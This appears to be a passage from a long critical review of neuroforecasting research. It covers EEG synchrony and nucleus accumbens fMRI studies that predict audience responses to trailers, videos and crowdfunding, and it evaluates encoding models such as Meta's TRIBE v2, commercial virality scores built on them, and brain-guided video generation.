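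The negative result is no more conclusive. With 14 pitches, a correlation of 0.13 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.43 to 0.62. Yun and colleagues calculated that their design had only a 38 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and they describe it as exploratory.

### Few items and many ways to measure

The table compares the brain measure with the viewers' own opinions in the five experiments that reported correlations for both.

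| Experiment | People recorded | Items | Public outcome | Brain measure | Viewers' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmochowski and colleagues | 12 | 20 advertisements | Ratings | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Barnett and Cerf | 58 | 13 trailers | Weekly ticket sales | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Leeuwis and colleagues | 30 | 24 songs | Streams after ten months | 0.41 (τ) | 0.36 (τ) |
| Hoshi and colleagues | 23 | 10 commercials | Naming it as a favourite | 0.87 | 0.65 |
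| Yun and colleagues | 28 | 14 pitches | Money raised | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The brain measure did better in four of the five comparisons, but the margins were small or the comparisons uneven, and the brain measures differed. The number of items matters more than the number of people. Recording a thousand people would give a very precise ISC for each of 13 trailers, but still only 13 data points for testing the forecast.

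With so few points, only large correlations are statistically significant. The threshold is about 0.63 for ten items, 0.55 for 13 and 0.44 for 20. If the true correlation between ISC and an audience's behaviour were 0.3, most experiments with 13 trailers would miss it, and any that detected it would overestimate it by more than 80 per cent. If journals and researchers favour significant results, the published correlations will be too high even if everyone is honest. A run of correlations between 0.7 and 0.9 from such small experiments is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

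Researchers can also compute similarity in many ways, and the choice of electrodes alone can change the result considerably. In Barnett and Cerf's appendix, the correlation between similarity and ticket sales averaged 0.39 over all possible sets of four electrodes, but the best set reached 0.92. They sensibly reported the result for all 32 electrodes, because picking the best set afterwards would have fitted the measure to those 13 films, and the high correlation would have meant very little.

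Frequency bands cause the same difficulty. In the regressions by Hakim and colleagues, higher ISC in the alpha band went with better ranks on all three of their measures, including the viewers' own choices, while higher ISC in the slower delta band went with worse ones. Yet in experiments by Dmochowski and colleagues and by Bridwell and colleagues, slow activity contributed most to the similarity between viewers. These findings may not really conflict, since Hakim and colleagues correlated the strength of the waves and Dmochowski and colleagues correlated the voltages, but they show that different laboratories have not yet tested the same version of the claim that ISC predicts popularity.

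The EEG measure that forecast public behaviour also differed between studies. Leeuwis and colleagues and Yun and colleagues each tested synchrony and frontal alpha asymmetry, a difference in alpha activity between the left and right sides of the forehead that researchers associate with wanting to approach something. Of the two measures, only synchrony forecast the public's behaviour for songs, and only asymmetry forecast how much money pitches raised.

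The brain region where ISC best predicts how people judge a message may depend on the message. In fMRI research on Islamic State propaganda videos, Michael Cohen, Leong and colleagues (2024) found that ISC in reward circuits predicted how persuasive viewers judged heroic videos to be. For videos about a community's suffering, ISC in regions that people use to think about other minds was the better predictor. Imhof, Schmälzle and colleagues (2020) found higher ISC in EEG for drinking-related health messages that people considered effective than for weaker ones. Both results concern judgements of the messages, not changes in behaviour. If the most predictive region differs between kinds of content, a single ISC score will not rank them all fairly.

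Researchers rarely test a measure on new items, although this would show whether it fits only one set. Hakim and colleagues list seven influential earlier studies that used EEG to predict preferences, with ISC or other measures. Five of them fitted a model to their data without testing it on held-out data.

Commercial interests add to the doubt, though they do not show that any result is wrong. Barnett and Cerf hold a patent on a method for measuring engagement. Three of the four researchers on the music experiment worked for Unravel Research, a neuromarketing company. The repeated-commercials experiment involved the drinks company Kirin's research institute, and six of its 18 commercials were for beer. The experiment's data are available only under a non-disclosure agreement, whereas Yun and colleagues have published their data, as have Hakim and colleagues. Hakim and colleagues also complain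 that neuromarketing companies often reveal neither their data nor their methods, so the companies' failures are unlikely to be published.

In a convincing test, researchers would choose the electrodes, frequency band and time window in advance, and compare the forecast with one from a good questionnaire given to the same people. They would need about 30 new media items for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, or about 85 for one of 0.3. Showing that EEG improves on the questionnaire's forecast when the two are combined could take more. Such a test is feasible, since 85 half-minute advertisements last less than 45 minutes, and the trailer and music experiments show that researchers can record brain responses before most of the public has reacted.

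## Audience forecasts from activity in reward regions

The older approach to neuroforecasting measures how strongly one brain region responds to each item, instead of using ISC. It averages these responses over a few dozen people and tests whether the items with the strongest responses also do best with the public. Most of this work concerns the nucleus accumbens (NAcc). The approach needs an fMRI scanner but little data on each item, and the main experiments use about two brain images from an item's first four seconds. It also relies on the disputed assumption that a stronger fMRI signal means more neural activity.

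### Which parts of a choice carry over to other people

Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market* that a small group's choices need not be the best guide to the public's choices. On their partial-scaling account, several processes contribute to a choice, and some of these are more widely shared than others.

The account takes its list of processes from the affect–integration–motivation framework, a model of how the brain makes choices. In this model, a quick emotional reaction comes first. The framework links the NAcc with positive arousal, such as excitement, and the anterior insula, a region folded inside the cortex, with negative or general arousal, such as anxiety. The medial prefrontal cortex (MPFC) then combines this reaction with memories, plans and circumstances, and motor circuits carry out the result.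 Two people may feel the same excitement when a shark appears on screen, but one may stop watching because they have a train to catch.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, express the idea as a formula for the utility U of option o to person i:

Uᵢₒ = Vₒ(shared) + Vᵢₒ(individual)

They tie the shared part to early emotional reactions and the individual part to the later weighing of value. On this view, a small group's choices can mislead a forecaster because the individual parts don't cancel out across so few people. The choices can also mislead if the group is unrepresentative, as when students are used to forecast for pensioners. The individual parts are then biased in one direction, and recruiting more students will not help. Measuring only the shared part would avoid both problems.

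Averaging choices across a group greatly reduces the first problem, differences in taste. If the shared part makes up only a tenth of the variance in people's choices, averaging over 32 people shrinks the individual part from 0.9 to about 0.03, while the shared part stays at 0.1. The shared part then makes up 78 per cent of the variance in the average. If the choices of about 30 people forecast badly, an unrepresentative group or a poorly matched task is therefore a more likely reason than differences in taste. This calculation leaves out the noise in brain measurements.

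### The opening seconds of YouTube videos

Tong and colleagues scanned 40 people and analysed data from 36. Participants first looked at thumbnails and titles and said which videos they wanted to watch. They then saw 32 videos, 54 to 172 seconds long, from the YouTube channels Discovery and Animal Planet. They had to watch the first four to eight seconds of every video, even those they had not chosen, but could then skip the rest. They stopped 74 per cent of the videos early and on average watched 48 per cent of a video's length. The experiment therefore measured attention capture inside the scanner, which few others have done.

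People watched more of a video when their NAcc was more active and their anterior insula less active during its first four seconds. MPFC activity predicted how long they watched only when averaged over the whole viewing.

To forecast the public's behaviour, Tong and colleagues averaged each measure over the group and compared it with two YouTube figures: view frequency (the logarithm of views per day since upload) and the share of the video that the average viewer watched. The table gives the variance explained, adjusted for the number of predictors, and the typical error in cross-validation, which tests a model on videos that were not used to fit it.

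| Forecast from | View frequency: variance explained | View frequency: error | Share watched: variance explained | Share watched: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | About 0% | 0.870 | 35% | 0.097 |
| Ratings of feelings | About 0% | 0.854 | About 0% | 0.122 |
| Brain activity | 28% | 0.790 | 16% | 0.120 |
| All three | 23% | 0.875 | 51% | 0.097 |

Only brain activity forecast view frequency. The correlation with NAcc activity alone was 0.46, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.70 for 32 videos. The 28 per cent is probably too high for new videos, because in cross-validation the brain model's squared error was only 14 to 18 per cent lower than that of the two models that explained nothing.

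The best single predictor of how much of a video the public watched was how much of it 36 people watched when they could skip, which can be measured without a scanner. Adding brain activity and ratings raised the variance explained from 35 to 51 per cent, but the cross-validated error stayed at 0.097. The model using brain activity alone was barely more accurate than the useless ratings model (0.120 against 0.122). The evidence that brain activity improves forecasts of viewing time is therefore weak, although viewing time is the closer of the two outcomes to holding attention.

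The result for view frequency is puzzling because people usually decide to click on a video before they see its opening, yet brain activity while participants looked at the thumbnails and titles forecast neither outcome. Perhaps YouTube recommends a video more widely if its opening keeps the people who click on it, but the experiment can't test that.

Tong and colleagues picked their 32 videos from a database of 2,950 so that they differed as much as possible in the share watched and in how people rated their thumbnails. This wide spread makes a relationship easier to detect, but it also makes the variance explained larger than in a random batch from the same channels. The public had watched the videos before the scans, so participants' earlier exposure could have influenced their brain responses. However, few participants recognised any of the videos, and excluding those who did so did not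 change the findings.

Research on advertisements also suggests that emotional responses matter early. Chan, Boksem and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signals of video advertisement liking*, analysed scans of 113 people from two countries who watched 85 advertisements. Brain activity related to emotion and memory predicted liking after the first three seconds, sooner than other kinds of activity did. The predictive value of emotion peaked early and then fell. This timing is consistent with what Tong and colleagues found for the NAcc, although liking an advertisement is not the same as choosing to watch it.

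### Audiences unlike the people in the scanner

If early emotional reactions are widely shared, they should forecast the behaviour of people who differ from the scanned group. Genevsky and colleagues tested this in 2025 by reusing scans of 33 people from the YouTube experiment and 32 from earlier research on crowdfunding. In that earlier research, reported in *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson scanned people deciding whether to give money to 36 documentary film projects on Kickstarter. NAcc activity forecast which projects would reach their funding targets weeks later, while the participants' own choices did not. A second group, with another 36 projects, produced the same pattern. Unlike the YouTube result, these forecasts concerned events that had not yet happened.

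The new data in 2025 came from two online samples. In one, 2,956 people saw the film projects in random pairs and picked the one they preferred from each pair. In the other, 992 people watched the first 15 seconds of each of the 32 videos and said whether they wanted to keep watching.

NAcc activity forecast the preferences of both samples. Together with MPFC activity, which was not significant in either, it explained 25 per cent of the variance between film projects and 22 per cent between videos, or about 21 and 16 per cent after adjustment for the number of predictors. The scanned people's own choices explained 10 per cent and less than 1 per cent, and neither result was significant. (For the videos, the article's text gives a t value of 4.09 for the NAcc, but the coefficient and standard error in its table imply about 2.8. Both are significant.)

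Genevsky and colleagues then ranked the online participants by how closely they matched the scanned group in age, gender, education and other demographic variables, and compared the most similar quarter with the least similar.

| Experiment | Online audience | Variance explained by scanned people's choices | Variance explained by NAcc and MPFC activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film projects | Most similar quarter | 19% | 21% |
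| Film projects | Least similar quarter | 8% | 23% |
| Videos | Most similar quarter | Under 1% | 19% |
| Videos | Least similar quarter | 4% (wrong direction) | 23% |

The brain forecasts were about equally good for both audiences, as the partial-scaling account predicts. The behavioural results fit that account less well. For the film projects, the scanned group's choices significantly forecast those of similar people but not those of dissimilar people. Genevsky and colleagues report the same pattern for the videos, but the choices did not significantly forecast either audience. If a group's choices fail to forecast even the people most like it, its unrepresentativeness can't be the whole explanation. The tasks also differed. Online participants judged each video after 15 seconds, while the scanned group chose from thumbnails and could later skip at any point.

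The researchers resampled their data 10,000 times to compare the brain and behavioural forecasts directly. In about 97 per cent of the samples, the behavioural forecast lost more accuracy from demographic mismatch than the brain forecast's median loss. This test is somewhat lenient because it treats the brain forecast's loss as fixed, when it is also uncertain.

An online panel also only approximates a market. The large samples' preferences correlated with actual success at 0.12 for the Kickstarter projects and 0.24 for the YouTube videos, and neither correlation was significant. All the online participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so even the least similar quarter was hardly a cross-section of the public.

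Genevsky and colleagues suggest that scanning 20 to 25 people is enough for such forecasts. To estimate this, they drew random groups of different sizes from the people they had scanned. The NAcc forecast reached significance with 14 people for the film projects and 23 for the videos. But these are the sizes at which the median p-value fell below 0.05, so around half of the groups that small would still have missed the effect. The calculation also used the same projects and videos throughout, so it doesn't show how well a forecast would do with new ones.

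### How closely two people's reward responses agree

Partial scaling implies that people's NAcc responses should agree more than their MPFC responses. Genevsky and colleagues checked this with the intraclass correlation, which measures how much people agree about which items rank high. The correlation for the NAcc was 0.44 in the crowdfunding experiment and 0.41 in the video experiment. The corresponding values for the MPFC were 0.27 and 0.20, and neither was significant.

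If 0.44 were the agreement between one person and another, it would be remarkably high for two brain images per item from a small, deep structure. But the intraclass correlation comes in two forms, one for single people and one for the average of a group. *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*, which used both to check how well observers agreed about individual animals, gives formulas that simplify to:

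- agreement between single people = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)
- reliability of the group's average = (F − 1) / F

Here k is the number of people, and F is the ratio of the variation between items to the variation that remains after removing differences between items and between people.

Genevsky and colleagues report 32 participants and an F of 1.82 for the NAcc in the crowdfunding experiment. The second formula then gives 0.45, almost exactly the published 0.44, while the first gives 0.82/32.82, or 0.025. For 0.44 to describe single people, F would have had to be about 26. For the videos, with an F of 1.70 and 33 people, the group figure is 0.41 and the single-person figure is 0.021. The published numbers therefore describe the averages of whole groups. Two individuals' NAcc responses to the same set of items correlate at only about 0.02 to 0.03.

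A signal that weak can still forecast an audience's response, because averaging across people preserves what they share and shrinks everything else. The next table starts from the single-person figure of 0.025.

| People averaged | Shared fraction of the variance in the average | Correlation of the average with the shared response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 14 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
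| 100 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The crowd's behaviour is an average over thousands of people, so it too mostly reflects what they have in common. The published coefficients imply that the scanned group's average NAcc activity, taken alone, correlated at about 0.46 with the online sample's choices of film projects and explained about 22 per cent of the variance in them. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.11 for a single scanned person's activity, which would explain roughly 1 per cent of the variance.

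The single-person figure is the relevant one for someone who wants one video to hold nearly everybody, and it is discouraging. If responses are normally distributed, a film project one standard deviation above average in the shared response would produce a stronger measured NAcc response than an average project in only about 55 per cent of people. Noise must account for some, perhaps most, of this inconsistency, so people's true reactions may agree a good deal better. Since everyone saw each item only once in the scanner, these data can't separate noise from real differences between people.

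The evidence that responses agree more across people in the NAcc than in the MPFC is also weaker than it appears. In single-person terms, agreement in the two experiments was 0.025 and 0.021 for the NAcc, and 0.012 and 0.008 for the MPFC, so the shared part of the response was about 2 per cent in the NAcc and 1 per cent in the MPFC. Genevsky and colleagues tested whether each figure differed from zero, but not whether the regions differed from each other. A rough calculation from the F ratios suggests that the difference would not be significant in either experiment. Agreement was higher in the NAcc both times, which mildly supports the idea that early emotional reactions are more widely shared.

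### Pooling 739 messages

Neuroforecasting studies usually test too few items. *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this weakness by pooling the raw data of 16 fMRI datasets, covering 572 people, 739 messages and 21,688 experimental trials. The messages included health campaigns, crowdfunding appeals, film trailers and YouTube videos. The study compared brain activity with the participants' own evaluations and with measures of success among large outside audiences, such as click-through rates, donations and view counts.

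Activity related to reward and activity related to thinking about other people were both associated with more effective messages, among individuals and in large audiences. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*, a statement from some of the researchers' own institution, describes the effects as small. The researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, that the average effect for large audiences was a Cohen's d of 0.22. This is equivalent, by the standard conversion, to a correlation of about 0.11, or a little over 1 per cent of the variance.

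How discouraging the 0.11 figure is depends on whether it describes group averages or one person's response on one trial. If it describes group averages, brain activity predicts almost nothing about which message will succeed, and the 20 to 30 per cent in the smaller experiments was largely due to luck or selection. Averaging over 30 people would strengthen a single-trial figure considerably. This second reading is plausible because the analysis used mixed-effects models, which can work with individual trials, and 0.11 matches the single-person estimate for the NAcc and film projects, though the match could be a coincidence.

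Participants' brain activity also added information about the messages' success at scale beyond what the participants said about them. According to Dolan, this information came from the regions for thinking about other people's minds, which include the MPFC. This fits poorly with the partial-scaling account, in which the MPFC contributes the considerations that do not carry over to others. However, an exploratory analysis fits the account well, because activity related to emotion was associated with success among large audiences but not with the scanned individuals' own evaluations.

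The mega-analysis does not independently confirm the earlier experiments. Its co-authors, who include Genevsky and Knutson, supplied all 16 datasets, some of which cover crowdfunding appeals and YouTube videos. Pooling reduces chance error from small samples, but if researchers were more likely to keep working on datasets that had given good results, the pooled average is also too high. Most of the participants came from rich Western countries.

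### Different signals for different messages

Genevsky and colleagues consider "market matching" as an alternative to the idea that early emotion always forecasts best. On this account, the brain region useful for forecasting depends on what people are choosing. The NAcc would be useful for entertainment, the anterior insula for insurance and other purchases that avert a loss, and the MPFC for choices that involve other people or the distant future.

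In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, smokers in a brain scanner looked at banners from a real anti-smoking campaign. Banners that evoked brain patterns typical of negative emotion and vividness had lower click-through rates online. A producer who assumed that any strong emotional reaction helps would therefore have chosen the wrong banners for this campaign.

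*Neural signals predict information sharing across cultures* (2023) used brain signals related to the self, to other people and to value to forecast how widely people would share news articles. The researchers trained their models on older American data, preregistered them and then applied them to new data. The models explained more of the variance in sharing than self-reports alone did, and the brain signals also forecast sharing across cultures more reliably. This design is stronger than most in neuroforecasting because the researchers couldn't adjust the models after seeing the new results. However, sharing is an imperfect measure of attention because people often share articles they have barely read.

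Market matching can explain almost any result unless researchers name the region beforehand, because any of several regions may turn out to be the right one. The same difficulty affects attempts to replace the scanner with cheaper equipment. In the EEG experiment with *Shark Tank* pitches, Yun and colleagues found that frontal alpha asymmetry correlated with the money raised (r = 0.66) and added information beyond the viewers' own predictions. With 14 pitches, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.20 to 0.88. Ramsøy (2026), in *From metric to model*, cites an earlier experiment in which asymmetry in the much faster gamma band was significantly related to how much people would pay for products, but asymmetry in the alpha band was not.

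### Existing items and new ones

All of these forecasts concern finished items. Ramsøy, who works for the neuromarketing company Neurons, stresses that such studies correlate a group's responses with market outcomes and did not produce a system that can judge new material without measuring anyone. A broadcaster with 30 finished trailers could scan a few dozen people and pick the trailer with the strongest response. The benefit would depend on how accurate the forecast is and how much the trailers differ.

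Designing a new item to raise NAcc activity requires the further assumption that whatever raises the activity also makes people watch. Genevsky and colleagues see opportunities for such design, noting that appeals for small loans attract more funding if they show a happy face, which can also raise NAcc activity. But the face might attract lenders through some other route, such as trust, with the NAcc response as a by-product. In that case, exciting the NAcc in another way, such as with a picture of cash, would leave lending unchanged.

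The mega-analysis, YouTube and crowdfunding results are all correlational. An experiment could settle whether activating reward regions changes what audiences do by making several versions of a message that differ in how strongly they activate those regions, and then measuring what a separate audience does. The mega-analysis researchers told Dolan that designing messages to activate reward and social regions is a major goal for future work.

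## Software that predicts brain responses and generators steered by it

Scanning a few dozen people for every draft of a video would be slow and expensive. An encoding model predicts the brain response instead, so a producer could score many drafts without recruiting anyone, and the scores could guide what a generator makes next. This would help to capture attention only if the model predicts brain responses accurately and its predictions preserve whatever part of the response is associated with watching. There is fairly good evidence that the predictions are accurate, at least in the cortex, but poor evidence that they track what people watch.

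### How TRIBE v2 works

In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, an encoding model that combines video, sound and language. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents it as a tool for neuroscience and medicine that lets researchers test ideas without scanning people for every experiment. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps by which the model works.

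1. Three existing AI models turn the video into numbers, called features, twice for every second of footage. V-JEPA 2 processes the images from the last four seconds, Wav2Vec-BERT the soundtrack, and the language model Llama 3.2 a transcript of the speech, with up to 1,024 preceding words as context.
2. TRIBE v2 compresses the features from each model to 384 numbers and joins them into a list of 1,152 for each half-second.
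3. A transformer, a type of neural network that can relate any moment in a sequence to any other, processes 100 seconds of these lists at once.
4. A final layer converts the result into a predicted fMRI signal for each second at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex. Because blood responds slowly, the model matches each moment of video with the signal five seconds later.

Training leaves the three feature models fixed and adjusts only the later steps, to bring the predicted signals as close as possible to measured ones. To keep the data manageable, the visual features are averaged over the whole frame, which discards where things appear on the screen. d'Ascoli and colleagues expect this to worsen predictions in early visual areas. It probably also leaves the model with little information about how a shot is composed.

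Meta's announcement mentions more than 700 volunteers, but Meta trained the model on 452 hours of recordings from only 25 of them and tested it on the other 695. Of the 25, four watched the sitcom *Friends* and four films, ten watched three-second clips, eight listened to spoken stories, and three watched silent videos. The configuration file on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, lists the same 25 people.

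An earlier version, trained on data from only four people, won a 2025 competition among 263 teams. Its predictions correlated with measured responses at 0.215 on average, compared with 0.210 for the runner-up. Accuracy on the same data has since risen by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of training hours, with no sign yet of a plateau.

TRIBE v2 also works on material unlike films. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave it pictures that each appeared for one second, it predicted strong responses to faces, places, bodies and written words in the regions where conventional experiments had found them.

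Predictions are less accurate beneath the cortex. In the eight deeper structures the team modelled, including the NAcc, correlations were two to three times lower. The public version covers only the cortex, according to *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, a model card from the academic software toolkit Brain Encoding Response Generator. This is a serious gap for forecasting audiences, because most of the forecasts from reward regions relied on the NAcc.

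d'Ascoli and colleagues also point out that the model treats the brain as a passive observer. The volunteers watched or heard whatever the researchers played to them, so the training data contain no examples of anyone choosing a video or abandoning one.

### Why a prediction can match a group better than a scan does

D'Ascoli and colleagues tested TRIBE v2 on new people by comparing its predictions with the average response of everyone who had watched or heard the same material. They also compared each person's scan with that average. In all four test datasets, the predictions matched the average better than most people's scans did. The gap was widest for 176 people who watched films in an especially powerful scanner. The predictions for this group correlated with its average at about 0.4, twice the median person's correlation.

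A single scan contains the shared response, the viewer's idiosyncratic response, and noise. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* mentions heartbeat and head movement as sources of noise. A prediction contains neither the idiosyncratic response nor the noise, so it can correlate better with the group than a single scan does, even if it captures the shared response imperfectly.

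Training also steers the model towards the shared part of the response. It minimises the average of (y − f)², where y is a measured response and f is the prediction. If f can't depend on who is watching, its best value is the average of y over all viewers. If a scene raises activity by 3 units in one viewer and lowers it by 1 in another, the best single prediction is a rise of 1, which describes neither of them. Over many viewers, the average comes close to the shared response.

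TRIBE v2 has a separate final layer for each person in its training data. In a random tenth of cases during training, it skips these layers and uses a general one for an "unseen subject". The public version always uses the general layer, so it predicts the response of an average person.

Doing better than one person's scan is a fairly low bar. By the arithmetic of the earlier worked example, someone whose scan correlates at 0.2 with the average of 175 others has a shared part of about 4.5 per cent of the signal. The average of only five such scans would match the group about as well as TRIBE v2 does. The prediction would also explain a little under a fifth of the variance in the shared response itself, so most of what viewers have in common is still missing from it. (These figures are rough because they treat the whole cortex as one region.)

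A model of the shared response is well suited to population-scale optimisation, and it usefully provides the equivalent of five free scans for any video. But an average can't reveal a divided audience. A video that excites half its viewers and bores the rest could get the same prediction as one that mildly interests everybody. Tailoring predictions to individuals needs more data. d'Ascoli and colleagues could adapt the model to a new person with up to an hour of that person's scans, which a video platform doesn't have for its users.

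### Virality scores

Developers have already built scores for social media videos on top of TRIBE v2. *TRIBE Virality*, by Bhartiya, combines predicted activity in several sets of brain regions into a score from 0 to 100. Reward counts for 30 per cent of the score, emotion for 25, attention for 20, social relevance for 15 and novelty for 10. Bhartiya gives no data on whether high-scoring videos do better, and calls the score a heuristic based on intuitions about what tends to perform well.

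Some of these intuitions fit poorly with brain-scan evidence. The attention component includes visual cortex, which responds just as reliably to a film shuffled so that it makes no sense. The emotion component includes the anterior insula, but Tong and colleagues found that people watched more of a video when this region was less active during the opening seconds. So if higher predicted activity there raises the score, the score moves in the wrong direction. The reward component uses frontal cortex because the public model doesn't include the NAcc.

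NeuroPeer's *Predict how brains respond to your content* advertises a "Hook Score" that supposedly measures activity in the nucleus accumbens and anterior insula in the first three seconds and predicts whether people will stop scrolling. In support, it cites Tong and colleagues, who measured those regions in a scanner. Their experiment doesn't validate a score from software whose output, by NeuroPeer's own description, consists of 20,484 points on the cortex, which doesn't include the nucleus accumbens.

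*Ad Brain Scorer* uses TRIBE v2 to give advertisements seven scores, each tied to a set of brain regions. The video-generation company Higgsfield offers a virality score and a "hold rate" for clips of up to 15 seconds and compares its service to a test screening. In its description, Higgsfield refers to a modelled audience but doesn't name the underlying model or report any comparison with real viewers.

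Meta's licence for TRIBE v2 covers only non-commercial use. That should discourage companies from selling scores based on it, but it doesn't stop them from training their own encoding models.

### Replayed moments on YouTube

*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, July 2026) compared predicted brain activity with what viewers did. Sahu and Pandey evidently ran TRIBE v2, although they describe their model as the winner of the 2025 competition, which was the first version of TRIBE. They name the released TRIBE v2 files, and their predictions cover 20,484 points on the cortex, whereas the first version covered 1,000 regions.

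The researchers used the first 60 seconds of 48 videos, 17 of them music videos and the rest from ten other categories, such as comedy, talks and science. They reduced the predicted response at each second, t, to a single number:

e(t) = √( (1/V) Σ P(v,t)² ),

where P(v,t) is the predicted signal at point v on the cortex and V is the number of points. The value is high when much of the cortex is far from its usual level, whether above or below it.

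Sahu and Pandey compared this curve with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows how often viewers return to each part of a video. Both curves tend to change in regular ways over a video. For example, people often replay openings, and predicted activity often declines. Before correlating the curves, they therefore removed a smooth trend (a quadratic function of time) from each.

The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.15. Soundtrack loudness did about as well, at 0.040. Restricting the calculation to visual, auditory, frontal, parietal or emotion-related regions didn't help, nor did using the medial prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula or the anterior cingulate alone. A pilot with only music videos had produced correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 before any correction for position, but these came from viewers' habit of replaying the start of a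 song.

A more flexible method did no better than a control that ignored the brain predictions. Sahu and Pandey trained a statistical model to predict replays from the whole pattern of predicted brain activity, and it got a correlation of 0.47 on videos they had held back. The control, which used the average replay curve of the other videos, also reached 0.47. The statistical model had learned the typical shape of a replay curve, which the quadratic trend had not fully removed.

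The correlation fell to 0.14 after the researchers removed a more flexible trend. They also checked whether each prediction matched its own video's replay curve better than other videos' curves, and repeated the check with the three sets of features that TRIBE v2 takes as input.

| Replays predicted from | Correlation with the video's own replay curve | Correlation with other videos' curves |
|---|---|---|
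| Predicted cortex | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Visual features | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Sound features | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Language features | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Only the visual features seemed to contain information about a particular video. The evidence was borderline (p = 0.06) but stronger when the researchers extracted the features another way (p = 0.004).

Sahu and Pandey suggest that an encoding model trained on a group removes the individual and momentary variation that a behavioural signal depends on. The point about individual variation is doubtful, because a replay graph combines many viewers, so their individual differences cancel. Viewers may also replay a moment for reasons that have little to do with how strongly the cortex responds, such as catching a missed word.

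Measured ISC had tracked an audience's behaviour within a television episode, so the researchers also tried to predict ISC. Since TRIBE v2 gives only an average response, they built simpler encoding models for four people who had been scanned while watching *Friends*. The models' predictions correlated with each person's measured responses at about 0.15 for new episodes and about 0.10 for feature films. The researchers ran all four models on the YouTube videos and calculated how similar the predicted responses were at each second. This similarity didn't track replays either (r = −0.04, p = 0.34).

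Measured ISC falls when viewers' minds wander, but predicted ISC can't capture this because each of the four models always gives the same output for the same clip. Sahu and Pandey also compared patterns across 1,000 regions at a single moment, rather than one region's activity over time. The result is therefore evidence against this way of predicting ISC, but only weak evidence about recordings of real viewers.

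The main result doesn't rule out a weak relationship. Correlations varied so much between videos that the researchers would have needed about 340 videos for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true average correlation of 0.05. They could, however, exclude an average much above 0.14. Noise in the replay data can't explain the failure to find a relationship, because two halves of the data agreed well with each other (a reliability of 0.82).

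The test was also limited to popular videos, because YouTube's graph was available only for those. They had at least 80,000 views, with a median of 13 million. Videos with higher predicted activity didn't have more views or likes, but a sample without unpopular videos is a poor test of what makes a video popular. The test couldn't include the NAcc because of the model's limits. Replaying a moment is only one form of attention capture. Data on when viewers leave, which YouTube gives to a video's creator, would better measure whether a video holds their attention.

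### Predicted cortex against ordinary visual features

A model predicts the brain's response to a video from the video's features, so the prediction can't contain information about the video that those features lack. It might still help by giving more weight to the features that matter to people. Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, tested this by forecasting memorability, the chance that people who have seen a short clip will later recognise it.

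Rodrigues ran TRIBE v2 on clips from two databases that already had memorability scores from human viewers. Rodrigues then used the same statistical method to forecast the scores, once from the predicted cortical response and once from V-JEPA 2's visual features alone. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and actual scores.

| Forecasts tested on | Predicted cortex | Visual features |
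|---|---|---|
| Memento10k (499 clips) | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem (820 clips) | 0.415 | 0.368 |
| VideoMem, after training on Memento10k | 0.377 | 0.301 |
| Memento10k, after training on VideoMem | 0.139 | 0.450 |

Before scoring the features, Rodrigues predicted that the cortical response would score at least 0.02 higher on Memento10k, but it scored 0.05 lower. Its advantage on VideoMem was not part of the original hypothesis, but it seems to be real. It held for all ten splits of the clips into training and test sets, and the difference between the two databases was statistically significant (p = 0.001). It is unclear why the results differ, though VideoMem's clips are longer and have different content.

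The comparison may be less closely matched than Rodrigues intended. The control's visual features consist of 1,024 numbers per clip, whereas d'Ascoli and colleagues report 1,280 for those that feed TRIBE v2, so the two sets may come from different versions of V-JEPA 2. If the control used a weaker visual model, the brain step would look better than it is. The failure on Memento10k is harder to dismiss, since TRIBE v2 was trained partly on brain responses to 1,102 clips from that database.

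The last two rows matter most for a generator, because its videos come from neither database. The brain step improved the forecast in one direction and ruined it in the other. Someone who ran only the successful test would conclude that predicted brain responses generalise well.

Rodrigues collected no new data from people. Memorability also differs from attention capture, because viewers in memory tests have to watch every clip, including those they would have skipped at home.

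### How a generator searches for a response

Brain-guided video generation puts a generator and an encoding model in a loop. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search to find videos that should strongly activate a chosen brain region.

1. **Propose:** The software writes 20 prompts. For each, it picks one option from every category on a list that includes subject, mood, lighting, camera movement and type of event.
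2. **Render:** A generator turns each prompt into a clip.
3. **Predict:** An encoding model predicts the response to each clip, and the average over the chosen region is the clip's score.
4. **Select:** The software keeps the best 30 per cent of the prompts as parents.
5. **Vary:** It makes new prompts by swapping parts between parents and changing some of the options at random.
6. **Repeat:** The best old prompts and the new ones go back to the second step.

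Video takes longer to generate than still images, so NEvo first searches for the best image, using 400 evaluations, and then uses 200 more to search for the best way to animate it into a two-second clip. Its encoding model is simpler than TRIBE v2 and doesn't process sound or language. The model predicts each voxel's response from V-JEPA 2 features by linear regression, fitted to two sets of fMRI recordings of people watching short videos.

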